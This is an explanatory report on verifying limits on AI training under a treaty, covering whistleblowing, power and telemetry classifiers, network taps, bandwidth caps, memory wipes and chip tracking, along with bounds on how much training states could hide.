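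Whistleblowing works better against large violations. If 100 people know about a secret run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only ten people know, it is 18%. A run just over 10^24 FLOP lasts a few days at the example site and might need no more than ten people. These figures treat each person's decision as independent, but fear of punishment can stop everyone from reporting.

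OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn of 2026 show how that fear can arise. The company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones. Employees who share that worry are less likely to approach an inspector, whoever is right about the dismissals.

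Regular private interviews with randomly selected staff offer some protection to those who report something, because an employer can't tell from the meeting alone who did. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person contact because a determined state could block employees from reaching the verifier any other way. In October METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews.

Inspectors also have to be able to use what employees tell them. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. That may work for a safety report, but a treaty would have to make an employee's account of an unlogged run sufficient grounds for searching the site.

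## Power sensors, telemetry and network taps

An inspector can read every record at a site and still miss a training run that nobody recorded. Sensors on power cables and taps on network links can pick up traces of unrecorded work, because chips must draw power to compute and must send data to one another to share a job. Slow links between racks and regular wipes of the chips' memory would make hidden training harder, though they wouldn't detect it.

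Most of the experiments date from 2026. Their results on distinguishing training from inference on a single chip are encouraging, but researchers have tested very little at the scale of a data centre.

### Why training and inference draw power differently

Inference runs only a forward pass, while training adds a backward pass and an optimiser update, which adjusts the weights. Because of this extra computation, training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

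The optimiser update is the most distinctive phase of training. It mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units have less to do and the chip's power dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip makes training particularly easy to recognise on a single chip.

Training on a large cluster adds a second pattern to the power draw. After the chips have computed their parts of a step, they exchange results, and most of them wait while the data moves. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. A chatbot doesn't produce this regular cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software adds them to the batch and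 removes them at every step.

The difference grows with the number of chips. Suppose 10,000 chips each briefly reduce their power draw by 250 watts about once a second. If they all drop together, the site's power falls by 2.5 megawatts. If each chip drops at its own random moment, the drops mostly cancel out, and the typical swing is only about 25 kilowatts, or 100 times that of one chip (the square root of 10,000).

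Power draw reflects the type of computation, not its purpose. A chip that writes synthetic training data or generates attempts for reinforcement learning is doing inference, and its power draw will look like inference. These cases are already hard to classify in principle, and a power sensor doesn't make them easier.

### Examples of forbidden work or recordings of declared work

Scher and Thiergart described two ways to use such signals. In the first, the verifier runs permitted and forbidden work on its own chips, including forbidden work disguised in every way it can think of, and records the signals. It uses the recordings to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new signals into types, and then applies the classifier to signals from the operator's chips.

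In the second method, the verifier gets temporary access to the operator's chips and records the signals that the declared work produces. It later looks for signals that differ from those recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) calls this a signature check.

A classifier may fail on a type of chip it wasn't built for, or on a disguise that nobody anticipated. The signature check avoids both problems, since it uses the operator's own chips and needs no examples of forbidden work. It is also harder to evade, because hidden training would have to look like a specific declared job rather than merely unlike training. But the verifier must record every declared job, and must do so on machines the operator controls. Baker and colleagues suggest recording declared work on the verifier's own hardware, which removes the operator's control, but results would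 again have to transfer between chips.

A classifier's alarm means that the signal resembles training, while a signature check's alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a weather simulation. The signature check therefore suits a site that runs a few fixed jobs, such as a chatbot service under a pause, but would be a poor fit for a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like.

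### Classifiers on single chips

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. They sampled the probe's output about 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering inference and three kinds of training on 17 open-weight models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, plus 25 non-AI workloads.

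The classifier first separates AI work from other computing, then separates training from inference. It sorted recordings into these three categories (non-AI, training and inference) with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Cutting the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 readings a second, made little difference, so a practical sensor could be much slower and cheaper than the one in the experiment.

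They then made 680 more recordings in which the operator tried to disguise training as inference in four different ways. When the classifier learned from three of the disguises and was tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of training in three of the four cases and 48–88%, depending on the model, in the other. Adding a rule to detect the optimiser update raised that 48–88% to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%.

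Rahman and Tajdari used no external sensor. Once a second, they read nine of the figures that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they built it from data on eight of the GPU models and tested it on ordinary, undisguised work on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate whichever model they left out.

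They also tested disguises against detection over five rounds. New disguises often worked at first, and some cut the existing classifier's detection rate to 6%. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Against the hardest disguises it had not learned from, it was right 43–87% of the time. Disguised training on several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, though no test used more than eight chips.

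Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favours the defender. That is probably too optimistic for a treaty, because their defender received examples of every disguise after each round. A real verifier would have examples only of disguises it had caught or invented itself. The rate against unfamiliar disguises is the better guide, and a state would have far more time than two researchers to find a good disguise.

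The classifier also wrongly labelled about 3% of the 30-second non-training windows as training. At that rate, 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day. A verifier can raise the threshold or require many flagged windows in a row, but errors probably cluster in particular jobs, and an honest operator running one of them would set off the alarm all day.

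### Whether to trust the chip's own readings

The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used pass through software on the operator's server, so the operator could invent them or replay readings from an earlier permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say a treaty would need a tamper-proof way to take the readings, signatures on the data sent to the verifier, and protection for the monitoring program.

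The readings are more useful when the suspect is a customer renting machines from an honest cloud company, because the customer doesn't control the software that collects the readings. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects several of the same readings, and a regulator that received them for customers' chips could in principle run a similar classifier on them.

An external meter is a partial check on forged readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power that a desktop computer's chip reported with readings from a smart plug. A verifier could similarly put a meter on each rack and follow up if the chips' reported power didn't add up to the rack's.

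Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for evidence that doesn't rely on the chip's readings. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle built around a fresh random number and times the answer. Different puzzles load different parts of the chip. One needs many parallel guesses, another needs a long chain of steps that can't run in parallel, and a third consists of the large matrix multiplications that AI work uses. A fourth test checks whether data is in the chip's fast memory. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer tends to come late.

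Such a test could help with compute accounting. If an operator claims 600,000 idle chip-hours, the verifier could send puzzles to a random sample of the supposedly idle chips. Slow answers would suggest that the chips were in use. But they wouldn't show what the chips were doing, and the puzzles use power and take capacity from permitted work. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators of use and don't claim that they would withstand a determined adversary.

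### A test of the signature check

In November 2026, Kimpson tested the signature check on one H200, using a current probe on its power cable to record 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The declared work was reading prompts, generating replies and standing idle, all with one small model of 168 million weights. He fitted the check only to recordings of this work, and set the alarm threshold with separate recordings of replies and idle time.

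The check scores each five-second window by how much it differs from the declared work. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained a complete training step, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

He also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. On the test day, he hid episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

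These results are less conclusive than they look. All 188 episodes used the same method of hiding, and in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began. The chip was active for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours of declared work. The monitor raised no alarms during that half-hour, but the sample is so short that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as six an hour.

One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would still mean about 1,100 an hour at the 10,000-chip site. Inspectors couldn't investigate them all, but they might be able to ignore scattered alarms and investigate only clusters. If false alarms on different chips are independent, about 19 would occur in a typical minute, while a hidden run on 500 chips could set off hundreds within seconds. This method would fail if something harmless, such as a software update, set off alarms on many chips at once.

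#### When the recordings are wrong

The signature check depends on the quality of its recordings, and Kimpson found that bad recordings can cause either obvious or unnoticed failures. When he left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. That makes the monitor useless, but the verifier would at least know to fix it.

If the operator trains a model while the verifier believes it is recording declared work, the monitor can come to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so the verifier has no sign that the monitor has failed. Kimpson got the same result without any cheating, by including idle time in the recordings used to set the threshold but not in those used to define normal work. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms.

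He draws several lessons for verifiers:

- Watch the operator's machines during the recording, so that it can't train a model at the same time.
- Record on several days. A small set of recordings from a single day flagged 29% of reply-writing on other days as abnormal.
- Run known training on purpose from time to time and check that the alarm goes off. The test run has to be hard to tell from declared work, because a faulty monitor can flag obvious training and still miss subtler cases.

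An alarm doesn't prove a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but may have an innocent explanation. The check is useful for rules that count discarded runs. It flagged every window of a training run that threw away all its weight updates, so an operator couldn't escape notice merely by keeping no model.

Kimpson also compared the signature check with classifiers. A classifier he trained on recordings from the same chip, including its declared work, also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the half-hour of reply-writing. Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers did worse on his recordings. One labelled all of his prompt-reading as training, and another missed one hidden run entirely. The two teams used different models and somewhat different equipment, so the comparison isn't a fair ranking,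 but it shows how badly a classifier can transfer even between two experiments on the same type of chip.

### One meter for a whole site

Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large job. Kimpson and colleagues instead ask whether one meter on the power supply to a data centre could reveal AI training. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one with a published model of training power and their own model of inference.

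Their method looks for the rhythm of about one cycle a second. A simple search for a fixed rhythm fails, because real training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links get congested. They therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, calculate how strong the swings in power are at each frequency.
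3. Find the path through the pieces that stays on the strongest frequency, with a penalty for every jump.
4. Declare training if the path's average strength is above a threshold.

When the operator did not try to hide training, this test detected at least 96% of simulated training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, close to the best any method could achieve on the same data. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looked for a fixed rhythm, fell from 98% to 23% as the rhythm became less regular.

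A modest meter is enough if it takes about two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second lowered it by a similar amount, because the high and low parts of each cycle cancel out. An ordinary billing meter, which typically records use every 15 or 30 minutes, would be far too slow.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. In 43 of the 46 settings they tried, the method still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows. The strongest disguise hid 73% of windows, but a test that combined the windows over a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

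Longer monitoring wouldn't catch all the remaining runs. Of the 200 runs simulated with the strongest disguise, 25 gave such a weak signal that the test would not have caught them on average, however long it ran. In small experiments, an operator using the disguise needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. That would be a heavy burden for a frontier run, but at the 10,000-chip site it would only lengthen a run of 10^24 FLOP from 3.3 days to a little over six. A state that badly wanted the model would probably accept the delay.

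The meter is also most useful at a site that isn't supposed to train anything large. The method worked at the simulated sites, which ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs that together made up 10% of the computing load. But a big permitted run would produce its own rhythm, which the method can't distinguish from another run's. The example site declared a training run on 1,000 chips, so its verifier might have to account for an alarm that lasts 20 days.

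Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of prompts, also produces a regular pattern in power use, as do some chips' power controls. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the known sources of such patterns at each site, which would require access to its hardware. Data centres may also install energy storage to protect the grid from sudden swings in demand, which would flatten the signal even when no one is cheating. The verifier would then need a meter between the storage and the chips.

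### Why energy is a poor measure of FLOP

A power meter records how much energy a site uses, so a verifier might hope to turn joules into FLOP. The relationship is simple on paper:

E = r × C + E₀

Here E is the total energy, C is the number of operations, r is the energy that one operation takes, and E₀ is the energy the machine uses for everything else. The verifier can measure E but doesn't know r, which varies a lot.

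Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that Nvidia A100s use per operation. With 16-bit numbers, one operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the values of the numbers. A thousand joules could therefore power anywhere from 4.6 × 10^14 to 9.1 × 10^14 operations. Across all the number formats they tested, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25.

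An operator can use this uncertainty to hide extra work. In a test on one A100, Kimpson and colleagues produced a run that used the same energy as a run doing only the declared work, but did extra work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The theoretical worst case is 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work in a smaller format can run faster.

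The verifier can narrow the range if it knows more. Each row of this table adds one condition to those above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The energy used and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the AI calculations they measured | 7.1% |
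| The chip's overhead power is that of a chip in use | 5.9% |

The result in the second row is not currently achievable, because the verifier has no reliable way to observe the operator's clock speed. Without knowing the clock speed, re-running the declared work barely helps, and the bound stays near 100%. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues leave that to future work.

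Even 5.9% would be too much for a strict limit. If the same share applied to the 10,000-chip site, it would allow hidden work at 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. That assumes the chips run at peak speed, which real training doesn't reach, but a large amount of work could still go undetected over a year of monitoring. Power is much better evidence of what kind of work a site does than of how much it does.

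### From one chip to 10,000

The experiments are all far smaller than the sites that a treaty would cover:

| Study | Signal | Hardware | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable | One H200 | 4 to 21 billion weights |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips at once | Training at up to 70 billion weights |
| Kimpson | Current in the power cable | One H200 | One model of 168 million weights |
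| Kimpson and colleagues, on energy | The chip's own energy counter | A100s, one at a time | Mostly repeated matrix multiplication |
| Kimpson and colleagues, on site power | Simulated power | One A100, to measure the cost of hiding | 30 million weights |

The two H200 studies aren't fully independent either. Both used the same model of current probe on chips hosted by Amodo Design, a company that offers researchers GPUs fitted with sensors. That service makes it easier for others to repeat the experiments, but the results may not hold for another type of chip or a different power supply.

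Putting a probe on every chip at the 10,000-chip site would also produce about 350 terabytes of data a day. At Kimpson's settings, about 200,000 16-bit readings a second, one chip produces 400 kilobytes a second, so the whole site would produce 4 gigabytes a second. The verifier would need to process most of this on site and keep only the scores and the suspicious passages.

Nobody has yet used an external meter to measure real training on many chips. Kimpson and colleagues say they plan to but don't currently have the hardware. The strong results from single chips don't show how well a rack-level or site-level meter would work.

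### Fingerprinting the network traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, but can later pick some at random and require the operator to produce the matching data. A separate facility then re-runs the declared work to check whether it explains that data.

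Data leaving the site would pass through the device in three steps:

1. The device overwrites parts of each packet's header that the operator could otherwise choose freely, such as certain identification numbers. The replacements are random numbers that both sides help to generate, so neither can choose them.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
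3. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light in the fibre, gives the operator a copy, so it can check that only hashes leave.

In this design, each side uses its own equipment to observe what the other's equipment does, and relies on the physics of the splitters to keep the other from interfering. The two sides therefore don't need to find a processor they both trust.

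The tap is meant to keep the results of hidden training from getting out, but it doesn't stop the training itself. If the operator trained a forbidden model and sent its weights abroad, the hashes would cover traffic that no declared job could explain. If the operator used the model to answer customers, the replies would not match those produced by re-running the declared model. The forbidden model could still do useful work inside the building, but its owner would struggle to benefit from it elsewhere.

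Cankaya and colleagues estimate that replies could still hide about 0.1 bits of data per token if a re-run matches them only approximately. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rates, the 10,000-chip site could leak 2 megabits a second and send out a 20-gigabyte model in about 22 hours. These are worst cases in which the operator controls every reply, but they show why the tap depends on re-runs that match exactly.

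Holding packets would delay inference by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which few chatbot users would notice. The operator would also have to store the traffic and produce it on request. If each token went out in its own message of about 200 bytes, the 10,000-chip site would send roughly 350 terabytes a day. Operators could reduce that by grouping tokens, and Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's costs.

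The device is still a design. In April 2026 Cankaya and colleagues had a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at that speed, so the parts look feasible. Cankaya's team thinks a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and wants security specialists to try to break it.

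The tap also covers only the cables it is on. It would miss data sent by radio or carried out by an employee on a hard drive, so the site would need physical monitoring as well. Taps on the internal network could record the data that chips send one another, which would give much more direct evidence of training, but the volume of traffic is far greater. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of internal taps to later work.

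### Slower links between racks

Scher and Thiergart's proposal to put chips into groups with slow links between them relies on one kind of work needing to move far more data than the other. Suppose an operator trains a model with 10 billion weights on several groups of chips, which combine their changes to the weights about once a second. At two bytes per weight, each group has to send about 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, a second.

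A chatbot needs far less bandwidth than training does. A group of 128 chips that writes 2,000 tokens a second per chip, at 200 bytes per token, sends about 0.4 gigabits a second. A cap of 1 gigabit a second would be enough for the replies, but each exchange of weight changes would take 160 seconds instead of one. For a model with 400 billion weights, each exchange would take almost two hours.

A cap rules out ordinary training across many groups, though not a run that fits inside one. It also gets weaker as developers find ways to train with less communication. Whoever sets the cap would have to assume the operator can train with less communication than published methods need, and leave a wide margin.

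Operators would lose some flexibility in serving models. Sending a one-terabyte model to a group through a 1-gigabit link takes more than two hours, so each group would need its own stored copy of the weights. Some operators read prompts on one set of servers and write the replies on another. The two sets exchange a lot of data, so they would have to be in the same group. Neither change should slow a well-planned service much. A site that also runs scientific simulations would be affected more, because simulations often need fast links too.

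Restricting network links is probably the most mature of the three network and memory measures, since ordinary switches can already limit a link's speed and a technician can unplug a cable. Proving that the limit stays in place is harder, because an operator that controls the switch can change its settings. The verifier would need its own equipment on the link and some way to confirm that nobody had added another cable.

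### Wiping the chips' memory

At regular intervals, a memory wipe clears everything the chips hold and reloads only approved weights. A training run whose latest weights are not approved loses them and has to start again.

If the 10,000-chip site wiped its memory every five minutes, an unbroken run at 35% of peak performance could use at most about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the treaty proposal requires approval. The site could still run an ordinary chatbot service, because the model's weights don't change during inference and the operator could reload them after each wipe.

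The wipe has to cover the server's own memory and drives as well as the chips, because a partly trained model saved on the server would survive a wipe of the chips alone. The verifier would therefore have to control all the storage that the chips can reach and check whatever they load against the hash of an approved model.

The time lost to each memory wipe depends on how fast the chips can reload. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Refilling it at 10 gigabytes a second takes eight seconds, or 2.7% of each five-minute interval. At 2 gigabytes a second it takes 40 seconds, or 13%. The wipe also erases cached data from conversations in progress, so the chips would have to process those prompts again. This matters most for long documents and for AI agents that work on a task for hours.

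A verifier might be able to check a wipe with something like Monfared and colleagues' memory test. The verifier could send enough random data to fill a chip's memory, then ask for a hash of it within a strict time limit. A chip that had kept a model in memory wouldn't have room for all the random data, and fetching the rest from elsewhere would take too long. Monfared and colleagues developed the test to measure how chips are used, and it would need much more work before anyone could rely on it to check wipes.

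Memory wipes are the least developed of these measures, with no known prototype that can run every few minutes, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*. Operators would also have to let a rival's equipment wipe their machines' memory hundreds of times a day, and a fault in that equipment could take a service offline.

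## Whether workload verification reduces the need to monitor facilities

A verifier can install a meter or network tap, or wipe memory, only at a site that it knows about and is allowed to enter. People who say that checks on workloads would let governments watch data centres less are usually talking about outside detection, while those who disagree are usually talking about on-site monitoring.

### The case that it reduces monitoring

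Without evidence about workloads, a verifier has to guess what a declared site does from what is visible from outside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* shows how rough such guesses are. Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at one data centre because the batteries looked finished, the turbines looked connected and Elon Musk had tweeted about it earlier. This method relies partly on a claim from Musk, an interested party, and estimates only the number of chips, not what they compute.

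If an operator can reliably prove what its chips compute, the verifier no longer needs to infer it from the turbines, heat and power use of existing buildings. Satellites would still help to spot new buildings at a declared site.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and better distributed training will let many small sites act as one, so finding only the big ones wouldn't be enough. Chips are also more directly connected than buildings to the activity that the rule covers, and they come from a narrow supply chain that governments can watch. In their proposal, the verifier first establishes where the chips are, either from declarations and inspections or by watching the factories. Cameras or on-chip mechanisms then keep track of them.

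The verifier can then look for a gap in a count:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips registered

Suppose factories have made 20 million chips, owners have scrapped 400,000 and the register lists 19.3 million. That leaves 300,000 missing, or 1.5% of the chips made. The verifier then knows that there are chips to find and roughly how many, which a satellite search that finds nothing can't establish. The count requires someone to inspect the scrapped chips, because an owner could report a working chip as broken. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

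Most of this saving comes from the chip register, though, because a verifier who knew nothing about workloads could do the same subtraction. Workload checks help indirectly, by giving owners a reason to declare their chips. If a treaty shut down every known site because nobody could check what it was computing, the owner of the 10,000-chip site would lose the use of all its chips by declaring them. If checks let the site keep serving customers, an honest owner would lose much less. Fewer chips should then remain undeclared, and those that do should be more suspicious.

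### The case that it adds to monitoring

Workload checks need access to the facilities where the chips run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that laws in the EU, the United States and China already require AI developers to report on their own systems, but that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Between rival states, almost every method in the previous sections puts equipment or staff inside the facility, and someone must then guard the equipment. Naci Cankaya's design for checks between states that distrust each other assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will constantly watch the verifier's devices, because he doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a capable state.

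Checking how people use a model requires especially close monitoring, because the verifier has to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and monitoring that data centre closely. Under this approach, the verifier depends more on that one secure data centre as the check on use improves.

The number of sites to monitor depends on how many chips a site can hold before it requires monitoring. A million H100s could fill at most 100 sites of 10,000 chips each, or almost 59,000 clusters of 17, the smallest size that the treaty proposal would require to be in a monitored facility. A regime with a low limit therefore has to move chips into fewer, larger sites before it can check their use at a reasonable cost.

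Under Plan A, the US-China deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and submit to inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack, and those that train AI would have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs and let someone confirm that they were running the code they claimed to be running.

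The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt their work at any time. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about tools that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Letting either government act alone deters cheating better, but it also lets one government turn off the other's data centres in an unrelated dispute.

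Astral Codex Ten argues that the burden of Plan A would fall on a small industry and hardly touch anyone else. The blog compares the plan to US rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, which also require factories and pharmacies to register and be inspected. It guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for how annoying regulation is. The Trump administration has already gone some way in this direction. In January 2026 it began requiring chipmakers to vet their customers, certify the physical security of their customers' customers and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. The blog's argument is a fair answer to people who fear surveillance of the public, but the blog concedes that governments would inspect data centres more than they do now.

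Strict workload verification also makes undeclared chips more useful to a cheat. If checks make forbidden training 100 times slower at a declared site, one hidden chip can do as much forbidden training as 100 declared ones. Without checks, an operator has little reason to hide chips, because it can train whatever it likes at its declared sites. Better checks therefore give governments a stronger reason to look for hidden sites.

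AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison fits facilities that have inspectors, but someone trying to hide a run would use a facility without them.

### Which monitoring goes up and which goes down

Both arguments are largely right, because workload verification and chip tracking affect different kinds of monitoring:

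| Kind of monitoring | Effect of workload verification | Effect of chip tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Judging from outside what a declared site computes | Largely replaces it | None |
| On-site monitoring of declared sites | Increases it, with equipment, guards and inspectors | Adds some visits to count chips |
| Searching from outside for undeclared sites | Makes it more important | Shows how many chips to look for |
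| Watching chip factories and sales | None | Depends on it |

People who design workload checks acknowledge that verifiers would still need to track chips and look for hidden data centres. When a reader objected that Cankaya's system needs, at a minimum, chip tracking that both sides trust, he agreed. He called hidden data centres a very important upstream problem, but left them out of his design because he thinks the solutions are more political than technical. Baker and colleagues also treat the absence of hidden data centres as a claim that a verifier has to check separately.

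A government that pays for taps and sensors in every declared data centre still has to find the undeclared ones. How far the two efforts can substitute for each other is partly a quantitative question.

### A bound on prohibited training

Let u be the share of the world's AI computing power that no verifier has located, and let k be the factor by which checks slow prohibited training on the rest. Untracked chips can do prohibited training at full speed, so they contribute u. Tracked chips make up 1 − u of the total and work k times more slowly. As a share of what the world's chips could do without any rules, the capacity for prohibited training is therefore at most:

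u + (1 − u) / k

If 1.5% of chips are untracked and checks slow training on the rest 100-fold, total training speed is about 2.5% of what it would be without checks (0.015 + 0.985/100). Checks that slow training 1,000-fold would lower this to 1.6%, and perfect checks would still leave the 1.5% from untracked chips.

| Untracked share (u) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Perfect checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
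| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1.5% | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 2.5% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The tracked and untracked chips contribute equally when k = (1 − u)/u, or roughly 1/u. If 1.5% of chips are untracked, that happens at a k of about 66. Above that, the untracked chips are the larger part of the problem, and money for better taps would probably do more good if spent on finding chips. If only 0.1% are untracked, better checks remain worthwhile until k is about 1,000.

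If an operator can leave 5% of its chip-hours unexplained, it can use at most 5% of its chips' time for prohibited training, so k, the factor by which compute accounting reduces the chip time available for such training, is 20. Raising k to 100 requires explaining 99% of chip-hours, and raising it to 1,000 requires explaining 99.9%. A verifier gains little from accounting for chip-hours much more precisely than it accounts for chips, because missing chips can be used for prohibited training full time.

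For other checks, k depends on what the operator does. In the previous section's example of a bandwidth cap, each exchange of weight changes took 160 seconds instead of one, which suggests a k of up to 160. But an operator that could train while sending 1% as much data would need only 1.6 seconds for each exchange, and k would fall to 2 or 3. For a run that fits inside one group of chips, k is 1. A government relying on the bound has to use the lowest k that a clever operator could achieve, which may be far below the k in the first published test.

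The bound is also a ceiling for the whole world, since it assumes that every chip owner takes part in the violation and that the chips work together perfectly. For a single state, the tracked term is smaller. Suppose a state declares 5% of the world's computing power and hides another 1.5%. Its capacity for prohibited training is 1.5% plus 5%/k, which is 2% when k is 10. The hidden chips contribute more than the declared ones once k passes about 3.3. For a country that hides the same amount but declares 71%, the share that Epoch AI attributes to five American companies, that threshold is about 47. So if the United States and China could hide similar amounts, inspectors should worry more about how chips are used at American sites and more about hidden chips in China.

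Even a small share of chips can break a fixed limit. About 90 H100s running for a year at 35% of peak would pass 10^24 FLOP, and no proposed tracking system could ensure that it missed fewer than 90 chips worldwide. At that limit, a determined state could cheat despite perfect workload checks and very good tracking, but these measures could keep its secret projects far smaller than the largest runs before the treaty.

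### How many chips could go missing

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The plan depends heavily on the untracked share of AI chips being small.

The 1.5% used above is the share of chips left untracked if governments track 98.5%. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, says the plan would reach 98.5% through mutual transparency and audited data centres called "whitesites".

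The plan's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a case in which China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides are competent. It gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. If the tails are equal, the estimate implies about a one in ten chance that the share would be higher than 1.4%.

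The two estimates are compatible but measure different things. The range covers what one government could divert, while the 1.5% would also include chips that other states hid and chips that owners had lost track of. The range also counts only diversions that leave no unambiguous evidence. American intelligence might have strong suspicions about some of these chips, which would be enough to demand an inspection if the treaty allowed one.

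The same discussion gives the median size of the secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. This would be 0.75% of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that exist worldwide at the start of 2029 in the scenario. At 35% of peak performance, 1.5 million H100s working together could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 11 days. The covert project in the scenario has only about 500,000, which would take about a month.

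*Additional research for Plan A* says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. It adds that such projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to speed up AI research substantially, because each hidden chip would then achieve more.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, less than half the median.

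Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%. If that figure includes the smuggled chips, they make up a third of it, or about 1.7% of the world total. If it excludes them, the smuggled chips equal half of it, or about 2.5% of the world total. Both shares are above the top of Plan A's range, although the low end of the smuggling estimate would fall within it.

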